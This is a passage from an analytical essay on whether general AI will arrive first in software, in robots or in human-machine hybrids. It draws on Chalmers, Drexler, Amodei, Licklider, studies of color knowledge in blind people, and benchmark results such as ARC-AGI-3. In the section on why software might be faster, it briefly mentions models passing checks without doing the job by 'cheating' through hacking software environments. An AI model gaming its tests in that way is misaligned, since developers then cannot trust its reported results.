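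We seem able to conceive of such a system without contradiction, and Chalmers holds that whatever we can conceive in this way is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't. He looks for one in theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version, which applies to some thoughts, and a strong version, which applies to all. Only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers, and he finds the weak versions much more plausible. For example, the concept *red* may well have a sensory ingredient, but it is hard to see why *two* would need one. Chalmers helped develop the theory about tools, and says the original argument for it assumes that some thinking happens without them.

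A pure thinker would have a limited mental life. It could think about logic, numbers, causes and its own existence, and could form abstract hypotheses about an outside world. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts *red*, *loud* or *dancing*. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama himself, only about "the person with such-and-such characteristics", because nothing would connect it to him.

Language would remove the last of these limits. A pure thinker that could also read and write might come to think about Obama by reading about him, just as people think about public figures they have never met. Chalmers attributes this to the causal history of the word "Obama", which leads back to the man. If he is right, other people's words can connect a system to things it has never sensed. The third premise of the symbol grounding argument, that only sensing and acting can make this connection,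 would then be false. A pure thinker that could read would still only partly understand *red*.

Chalmers calls his quick arguments "far from conclusive". Conceivability is also a weak guide to possibility when nobody knows exactly what thinking is. And he shows at most that a pure thinker could exist, which leaves open how one would come to exist. He believes that a person born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think. Someone who holds that intelligence develops only through bodily interaction could therefore accept that pure thinkers are possible and still doubt that any training process could produce one.

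Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, which Chalmers describes as an indirect kind of sensory grounding. He argues that a lack of senses isn't a good reason to deny that language models think, though he doesn't claim that they do.

### Why software might be faster

One practical argument for software is the data available to train it. Fortune (2026) reports that robotics has no equivalent of the internet text that language models learned from. Software's other advantages arise after the initial training.

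The most important may be that trial and error is cheap when a computer can check the results. A program can run tests on a piece of code and a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof, without anybody reading either. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay by K. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, compares this to winning or losing a game of Go. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

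$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 500 (illustrative figures), the chance of at least one success is more than 99%. Reinforcement learning on the successful attempts then gives the next version of the model a higher *p*. A data center can run all 500 attempts at once. The robot arms that stood three bottles upright took a median of four minutes per attempt, so one arm would need about 33 hours for 500 attempts, and somebody would have to lay the bottles down again each time.

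This works well for programming and mathematics but less well for management or teaching, where no program can check whether the work was good. A model can also pass a check without doing the job. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists "cheating" by hacking software environments among the behaviors developers have already seen. The forecast therefore requires that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

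Amodei's main evidence that progress is broad is the scaling laws, the finding that adding computing power and training tasks makes AI systems predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill. He describes this as a decade-long record, though he has a commercial interest in its continuing. The record is strong evidence about measurable skills but weaker evidence about others, because the skills that researchers can measure tend to be the easiest to check.

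Software in a data center is also easier to copy, because a new copy doesn't need a new robot. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software they use could slow them down.

Finally, AI can help to improve AI. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI will gradually automate AI research. The conclusion follows only because the first premise is so strong, and it implies nothing about speed. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought automating even narrow parts of the work would help, because researchers could test their ideas much faster.

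According to Amodei, by early 2026 AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and substantially speeding up work on the company's next models. He thought AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself. The software route benefits most from this because so much of AI research is software work, so a better coding model can help write its successor in a way that a better laundry robot cannot.

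Some people in the robot business expect the opposite order. The Security Industry Association's *RGI on the Path to AGI* (2026) predicts that general intelligence will appear first "in bodies, not in browsers". It argues that physical work has clear criteria for success, customers willing to pay and a "data flywheel", meaning that robots at work generate the data that improves them. But the criteria are at least as clear in mathematics and programming, and companies already pay for software that does office work. The flywheel is a better argument, but it applies only once many robots are at work. Quoted in Fortune, the head of Skild, a company that makes software for robots, argues for this reason that whoever deploys robots first will win.

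### From software to bodies

In this forecast, general capability then moves from data centers into machines. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because building the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory design new ones. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, there would be a "tsunami of investment" once capable robots seemed within reach.

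Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. In the second, robots replace those workers in fully autonomous factories. In the third, very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Some forecasters expect the later stages to come very fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as expecting "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two.

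In the first stage, the AI does physical work by giving instructions to people, as Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent does with its helper. A cloud-hosted system could therefore affect the physical world long before it had robots, though only as fast as people could do the work.

The argument is weakest on the transition from people to robots. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that such accounts describe a superintelligent AI that "solves robotics" but never specify what it would have to solve. This assumes that intelligence is the main thing robots lack. If robots also lack durable hands, or data that only working robots can supply, better software will help less. Second Thoughts describes its own reasons for expecting capable robots soon after AI can do most knowledge work as "handwaving", and notes that more than a quarter of US economic output comes from industries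 that depend heavily on physical labor.

Simpler robots can also spread more slowly than expected. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant recalls visiting a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches so well that he wrote an article predicting they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still far from everywhere. His median estimate is that AI will stop needing people in 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never will.

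If anything, slow progress in robotics supports the claim that software comes first, because robots would lag further behind. Slow robotics progress would delay AGI only under definitions that include physical tasks.

### Many services or one general agent

General AI in data centers could take at least two forms. Drexler describes one in *Reframing Superintelligence*: a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a document. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when existing ones can't do what a customer wants. The collection could then cover practically every task, although no single system in it would be general. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his January 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explains that comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays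 in AGI.

In Drexler's model, developers gather experience from every system in use, then train and release a better version, which doesn't change itself as it works. His example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day across a whole fleet. This partly answers Paolo and colleagues' call for continual learning, since no individual car has to learn if the fleet's developers do. The approach helps less when a system encounters something new and has to adapt immediately.

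In Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", each copy of the AI is general. The model he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can pursue tasks for days or weeks without supervision. Millions of copies could work separately or together. Any one of them could write a novel, prove a theorem or direct an experiment, whereas in Drexler's account a customer might need a different service for each task.

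Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop Drexler's idea into "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might send a second to search for news and filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze them, and then combine the results. They think cost will encourage this arrangement, because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) similarly proposes societies of domain specialists, but describes their success as depending on whether they cover enough domains, resolve disagreements between specialists and pass information between fields.

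A patchwork might also be harder to recognize. Developers can test a single model before release, but a network of agents from many companies may have no release date and no owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across many cognitive domains.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 suggest

Part of the case for a patchwork of many weak agents is already out of date, because individual agents have improved much faster than it would suggest. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model came close to the full set of human cognitive abilities. One of their reasons was that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR, the nonprofit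 that produces these measurements, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about as far as METR's tasks can measure.

They also don't look much like the specialists in Drexler's report. The same Astra model drafts legal documents, does expert mathematics, writes code and gives instructions to robot arms. A company that wants a new service can often give a general model different instructions and tools instead of building a system for it.

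But Drexler was right about much of the organization around the models. AI Prospects notes that systems with several components have become dominant, and that coordinating them has become a central problem. Astra scored very differently under two harnesses, which shows how much can depend on the software around a model. Companies still train a model and then deploy it, and improvement comes mostly from the development process. OpenAI used other models to help supervise Astra's training, which is closer to Drexler's research services than to an agent that rewrites itself.

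The emerging form therefore seems to be a mixture, in which copies of one general model fill many bounded roles. This is compatible with both accounts, since Amodei allows for groups of copies fine-tuned for different tasks, and Tomašev and colleagues say that the agents in a patchwork could all be copies of a single base model. Specialist models may still take over routine work, but their lower cost is now a better reason to use them than any inability of the general model to do it.

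Tomašev and colleagues also expect that some members of a patchwork may be people. A network of agents could set the goals, coordinate the work and hire human experts for narrow tasks or anything that requires physical action. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as AGI in a weaker sense, provided the people did only what the agents assigned them. If the people also helped choose the goals, it would be hard to say whether the intelligence belonged to the software alone or to the software and people together.

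## The case for people and machines advancing together

Advocates of human-machine integration claim that the most capable system will for a long time, and perhaps always, be a person joined to a machine. The claim has to be about the most capable system because any team that includes a person already matches people across a wide range of tasks, even if its software is poor, and so would count as AGI. *GPT is all you need* proposes a "Hybrid AGI" of people and AI systems in continuous partnership, with human minds as irreplaceable parts. This proposal needs an argument that human minds are irreplaceable, because if the software would do just as well alone, adding a person wouldn't make the system more capable.

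### What Licklider and Engelbart predicted

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) started from a record he kept of his working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on hearing speech in noise into comparable form, then saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but concluded that computers should take over this preparation while people set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. People would also handle very unlikely situations, which are so numerous that the chance of meeting one is often too large to neglect.

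Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would work together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. By that estimate, there were about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

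The interim has lasted far beyond 1980. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) thinks Licklider was on the right track about how long computers would mainly assist people. He also notes that speech recognition, which Licklider expected in about five years, took 62. Part of the delay, he explains, is that today's methods need far more computing power and digitized text than anybody had in 1960. Developers now have both, so the length of the interim so far is weak evidence about how much of it remains. Karpathy wrote that computers had begun to make a dent in "thinking" only in about the previous year. By 2026, Astra's legal drafting included some of the formulating that Licklider had reserved for people.

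In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) treated a trained person and her language, tools and methods as a single system. He thought the increased intelligence belonged to the whole system rather than to the person alone. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and anyone who hurried had to write larger. Engelbart inferred that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records and probably developed different ideas. Computers would instead change people's tools for the better.

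He also expected the gains to build on each other, because better tools let people devise better methods, which lead to better tools. He therefore recommended starting with a group of four to six programmers who would improve their own programming and use each improvement in their work on the next. Amodei describes a similar process in which AI helps to build its successors, but Engelbart's version has people at every step.

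Engelbart expected the improvements to continue until dozens of disciplines, from engineering to the social sciences, had all stopped advancing. That is much more open-ended than the interim period Licklider described. Engelbart gives good reasons to think a person with a computer can keep getting better, but even if he was right, a computer working alone could get better faster and overtake the pair.

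### Screens, wearables and implants

In the loosest form of collaboration, a person and a machine take turns working through an ordinary screen. Engelbart imagined an architect who designs a house on a hillside with the help of a computer he calls his "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Many professionals already work this way, including the lawyer who drafts with Astra.

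A closer arrangement is constant assistance, in which a wearable device sees and hears what its owner does, remembers it and offers help without waiting for her to open a program. Its philosophical basis is *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another character, Inga, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the information guides them both in the same way, whether it is stored in a notebook or in the brain.

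Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person looks up as part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, always has easy access to it, and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people. A device that its owner never takes off would be more accessible, and *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* considers the question for HoloLens, a head-worn display.

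Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant also composes new material. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" for results that fall between what a person intended and what an outside process contributed. For instance, a lawyer who has an assistant finish her argument may approve of an ending she never had in mind.

This makes it hard to combine Licklider with Clark and Chalmers. In Licklider's partnership, the person is useful because she judges what the machine produces, whereas Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he doesn't judge what is written in it. The more automatically a person trusts her assistant, the better it fits the theory of the extended mind and the less judgement she adds. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) may well be right that people naturally build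 hybrid thinking systems out of whatever is available, but if the person accepts everything the software produces, the hybrid has roughly the abilities of the software alone.

The closest way to join people and machines is a direct connection to the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that phones have already made people partly machine, but that people can send information only as fast as they talk or type, which is much slower than they take it in through their eyes.

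The broadest version comes from Altman's 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He thought the merger had begun years earlier, because phones told people what to do and search engines determined what they thought. He wrote that it might continue with electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might become "really close friends with a chatbot". His merger therefore doesn't require an implant, although he has since backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* reports that the company was valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a critical blog post, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs in January 2026. Musk and Altman therefore both have a commercial interest in the merger they forecast.

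### Why people might stay in the system

One argument for integration is that people supply goals, judgement and bodies. Goals are the weakest part of this argument. Somebody has to decide what a system is for, but they can do that without taking part in its thinking, just as a client decides what an architect should build without helping to draw it. The need for human goals is a reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't suggest that a joint system will think better.

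Human judgement is more promising, particularly in work that no program can check, where a person's opinion may be the best signal available. It may also help in Licklider's unlikely situations, since a model's training data may have contained nothing like them. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly models improve at such work. Whether today's human-machine teams outperform software alone is a question for experiments.

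The simplest argument is that people have bodies. Cloud-hosted software can't wire a house or lift a patient, and robots still do such work badly or not at all. A system that includes people doesn't have to wait for better robots. This advantage could last for decades if robotics advances slowly, but it gives no reason to think people will always be part of the most capable system.

Another argument is that integration keeps people relevant. Altman reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should form one team. Otherwise, he guesses, people will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses a similar doubt that people will keep their grasp on the world without a faster fusion of man and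 machine. The hope, as the magazine Dazed describes it, is that tying AI to human brains might be the only way to make sure it takes people along.

These are reasons to want a merger, but they don't show that merged systems will be the most capable. If software does better alone, companies and governments that leave people out will have an advantage over those that don't. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017) points out that Altman's account assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. A physical connection to the brain wouldn't guarantee this, because a machine that gains nothing from the connection has no need to keep it.

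Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects to the goal itself, arguing that humanity would disappear even in Altman's good outcome. Altman does write of people designing their own descendants. Whether this amounts to extinction depends on whether someone who gradually adds machine parts to her mind remains the same person. Clark and Chalmers would accept the first steps, since they think Otto's self already includes his notebook. It is much harder to argue that the person survives in a system where the human part does almost nothing.

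### Bostrom's objections to implants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that many healthy people would use brain implants any time soon. Implants can cause infections and bleeding, and their electrodes can move out of place. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A person with a severe disability may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit. A device that worked without surgery would avoid most of these risks.

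It wouldn't avoid Bostrom's next point, that people can already get most of the benefits through their eyes and ears. He puts the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits a second. The brain also has a large visual system that is very good at interpreting what arrives.

A case in Clark and Chalmers supports him, although they were arguing about something else. Tetris players must judge whether a falling shape fits a gap. Turning the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, whereas turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers imagine an implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does, and see no reason to count using the implant as thinking unless using the button counts too. If they are right, moving a tool inside the skull doesn't by itself make the combined system more intelligent. To do that, an implant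 would have to be faster than a screen or do something a screen can't.

Musk could reply that Bostrom's figure concerns input, while his own complaint is about output. This is partly fair, since fingers and voices carry far less information than eyes do. But Bostrom also argues that the limit is the brain's own processing, so more incoming data wouldn't make anyone think or learn much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, which make up nearly the whole brain. By the same reasoning, a faster output channel can't transmit decisions that the brain hasn't made yet.

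Kurzweil proposes to get around this by adding processing power as well as a connection. Bostrom answers that an artificial replacement for most of the brain's work would itself be artificial general intelligence, so there would be no need to put it in anybody's head. Kurzweil's own forecast supports this argument, because he expects the nonbiological part of people's intelligence to keep growing until it does most of the thinking.

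The medical objection and the objection about eyes and ears don't apply to screens and wearables, and are even reasons to prefer them. But the limit on the brain's processing affects every form of integration. If AI becomes as much faster than people as Amodei expects, a person who has to approve each step will slow it down, whether she reads its work on a monitor or receives it through an electrode.

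### People as the software's hands

The roles can also be reversed, with software in charge and people doing what it can't. Licklider already knew of some large computer-centered control systems in which the remaining operators mostly did jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He called these systems semi-automatic and did not count them as symbiosis.

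Some recent philosophy takes the arrangement more seriously. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges the assumption that an extended mind always has a living creature at its center. It considers "human-extended machine cognition", in which people extend a machine's cognition as the notebook extends Otto's. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* suggests that this could help engineers build intelligent systems, because people and machines have different strengths. A simple example is Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent, which has a human helper.

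RentAHuman, a website from early 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people for physical errands. It illustrates the arrangement, but its number of sign-ups shows how many people would like the work, not how much of it there is. Measuring that would require counting the errands that agents ordered and paid for and that people completed. It would also require knowing who wanted each errand done, because if a person told the agent to arrange it, the software is only a new way for one person to hire another.

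If agents did hire people in large numbers, it would undermine the hope that integration will keep people relevant. Someone who supplies only physical labour has no say in the goals and adds no judgement, and a robot that did the same errand reliably for less money could replace them.

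## Whether models without bodies understand the physical world

If people need bodily experience to form concepts, anyone who lacks an experience should also lack part of any concept that depends on it. A person blind from birth should have an incomplete concept of color, and a language model should be missing far more, because it has never seen, touched or lifted anything.

People who doubt that bodies are necessary think text records so much of what people have learned through their bodies that a good enough model can recover most of it. They therefore expect any gaps to shrink as models improve, even without bodies.

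Both sides can accept that today's models have some gaps in their understanding of the physical world, so finding one is weak evidence for either. Chalmers, for example, thinks a being without senses could never fully grasp *red*. Where the gaps are and what closes them is more informative. If bodies matter, the gaps should be largest for words about sensing and moving, and more text shouldn't be enough to close them.

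### What people born blind know about color

Someone who has never seen can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, but has to learn about color from other people because no other sense detects it. This makes color a good test of what language can teach. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people have a general understanding of how colors relate, including that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle.

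Much of the detailed evidence comes from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues. In 2021 they reported that adults blind from birth were less likely than sighted adults to call bananas yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a color than two cars, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants evidently understood that a fruit's color depends on what kind of fruit it is, whereas a manufacturer can paint a car any color. John Locke had supposed the reverse, that people born blind might memorize facts about color but would not understand it.

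In an earlier experiment, the same group asked people to sort and rank animals by appearance. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about color, even though sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known color best. Bedny's group concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. A language model could also make such inferences.

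People can also know about color without using it. *Haptic Compensation* describes another study in which most blind participants named the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use color when grouping the same items. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, studied an association that parents are unlikely to teach. Sighted people tend to think red is heavier than yellow. People who lost their sight early in life think so too, but less strongly, so language seems to pass on a weaker version of the association.

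Some theories hold that understanding a word like "sparkle" involves partly reliving the sight of something sparkling. Using brain scans, *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no sign of this in sighted people, whose early visual areas stayed at or below their resting level when they heard spoken words. It also found no especially large differences between blind and sighted people anywhere in the cortex. However, some experiments with color words did find responses in sighted people's visual areas that were absent in blind people, so these theories may still be right about color.

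This evidence shows that language can supply much of what a missing sense would have taught, but not that it can replace every sense at once, because blind people still have bodies. Someone who has never seen sunlight has felt it on her skin, and she learned the word "bright" from people who could respond to what she was doing. The evidence is therefore compatible with Harnad's argument, which requires only that some words connect directly to the world.

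### How closely models' ratings match people's

Language models come much closer to lacking every sense. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rate about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Of the 18 scales, seven covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or legs.

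The researchers tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. Each model rated the words four times, with instructions almost identical to those people had received. At first the models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word.

GPT-4's ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings, where 1 means the two rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. The correlation was much weaker for ratings related to the body. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5 on movements of the feet and legs.

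People don't fully agree with one another, so the researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed among themselves. They found no credible evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales that don't ask about the body, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4.

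The human benchmark for the senses and movement came from far fewer pairs of people (105 and 196 per scale, against 22,730 for the other scales). Small samples make a shortfall harder to detect, yet the models still did worst on these scales. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, but GPT-4's apparent successes on touch and taste warrant some caution.

Xu and colleagues then asked whether training on images explained why some models did better. They measured how closely people's ratings on each scale correlate with their ratings for vision. The correlation is strong for how easily people can imagine a thing (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01). GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that correlate most strongly with vision. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. On the vision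 scale itself, the earlier version of the study reports a correlation with people's ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4.

This fits the idea that a model needs at least some sensory input, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performs about as well as GPT-4, and take this as further evidence that models still struggle with sensing and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so if it matches GPT-4, better training on text can apparently produce much of the improvement that seemed to come from images.

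*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports a result that supports the same conclusion. Further training on a subset of people's sensory and movement ratings substantially improved models' own ratings. The models improved without having bodies, but they relied on ratings from people with bodies to do so.

The ratings support only limited conclusions. The OpenAI models date from mid-2023, so the results are weak evidence about Astra. The task also tests less than understanding of the physical world. A model could accurately rate how much people use their legs in soccer without being able to predict where a ball will roll, or the other way round.

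*The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer and open models on a more open-ended task. In experiments of this kind, people list the properties that a concept brings to mind, and they mention sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract nouns. The paper found a large and consistent gap between people's answers and the models'. The difference therefore persists in models newer than those of 2023 and extends to abstract words.

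### What researchers find inside the models

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what it has learned, so researchers have also looked for knowledge of the physical world inside the network or tried to draw it out with a few examples. Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3, which had trained only on text, what "left" meant in a small grid made of characters, then tested whether it could use "right" in a similar grid. They did the same with color names and numerical color codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest could apply several words it had been given no examples of. This suggests that the model had already learned roughly how the words relate to one another, and that a few examples were enough to connect them to grid positions and color codes.

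Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama 2 models the names of places and events and recorded the activity inside the network. Using a linear formula, they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or when an event happened, from this activity. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. Text also contains plenty of this information, because people tend to mention neighboring cities together. Knowing where cities are is also very different from understanding physical objects well enough to judge, for example, whether a sofa will fit through a door.

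*The Grounding Gap* examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, a newer method that breaks a network's activity down into separate features that researchers can try to interpret. It found features related to sensation and movement, internal states, and social life. The models therefore seem to represent some of the dimensions that they neglect in their answers, so part of the gap may come from which associations a model produces when asked.

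Vision tests check spatial ability more directly. BabyVision is a set of 388 questions about basic visual skills, such as following a path through a maze or tracing one line through a tangle. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 16 adults scored 95.0% on the mazes and 89.5% on the lines. When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored about 50% on the full set. Gemini had trained on a vast number of images, so images alone had not given it skills that most children have. However, the result is several model generations old, and the cause could be that models lose fine detail when they compress a picture into tokens, rather than that they lack a body.

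### Learning by acting in a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of Ma and Narayanan's claim that a system can learn cause and effect in a non-physical environment. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, though they draw on simple physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing.

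Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. In this sense, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score rewards learning quickly. If a fairly typical successful player needed *h* moves to complete a level and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for that level is

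$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, when it could earn at most 4% for the level anyway. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model was slow as well as that it was lost.

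At the launch in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% after a later rescoring. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness. The scores are reasonably comparable because both come from a minimal setup that doesn't favor any one company's models.

Astra's better-known score of 99.9% comes from a second harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Comparing 99.9% with the launch scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of better memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, made the same mistake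 by comparing 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness.

| Model | Games | What it keeps between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes and hidden reasoning | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Visible notes and recent moves | 13.3% |
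| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Notes and hidden reasoning | 38.3% |

Memory can matter more than thinking time. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score on the Standard harness. The adapter may be the fairer choice for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need more exploration than people do, but says this was wrong for the best models.

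Researchers disagree about why earlier models did so badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is perception, not planning. This would help the case for embodiment, because models usually receive each frame as a grid of numbers and have to work out that some of them form an object. The paper's agent cleared 143 of 183 levels in the public games, typically using about three-quarters as many moves as the human baseline on those it cleared. *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception was the limit. On a variant of one game, a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, which would be hard to explain if the model couldn't make out what was in the frame. But a harness can also help a model interpret what it receives, and results on public games are weak evidence because developers can study those games in advance.

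Astra's results are strong evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar rules by acting in a non-physical world. They are weaker evidence that it can understand the physical world, because the games pause while the model thinks, always respond to a move in the same way, and often let the player undo it. Gravity in such a game is a rule about which squares move down, which a player can learn without any sense of weight.

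It is also unclear how much of Astra's skill came from playing and how much from training. ARC Prize suspects that developers had already trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colors, although nobody had given it that information. The semi-private games make such training less likely for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't inspect what a company trains on.

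### What behavior can settle

All these results are compatible with the view that the body is part of thinking, and with Harnad's view that symbols need a connection to the senses. Bakshi objects more generally that progress on benchmarks can't show that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence if the benchmarks don't test for all of them.

Defenders of this position have difficulty saying what difference grounding makes. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing the concepts of a text-only model with those of a grounded one. If researchers can't measure any difference, they have little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question they are studying.

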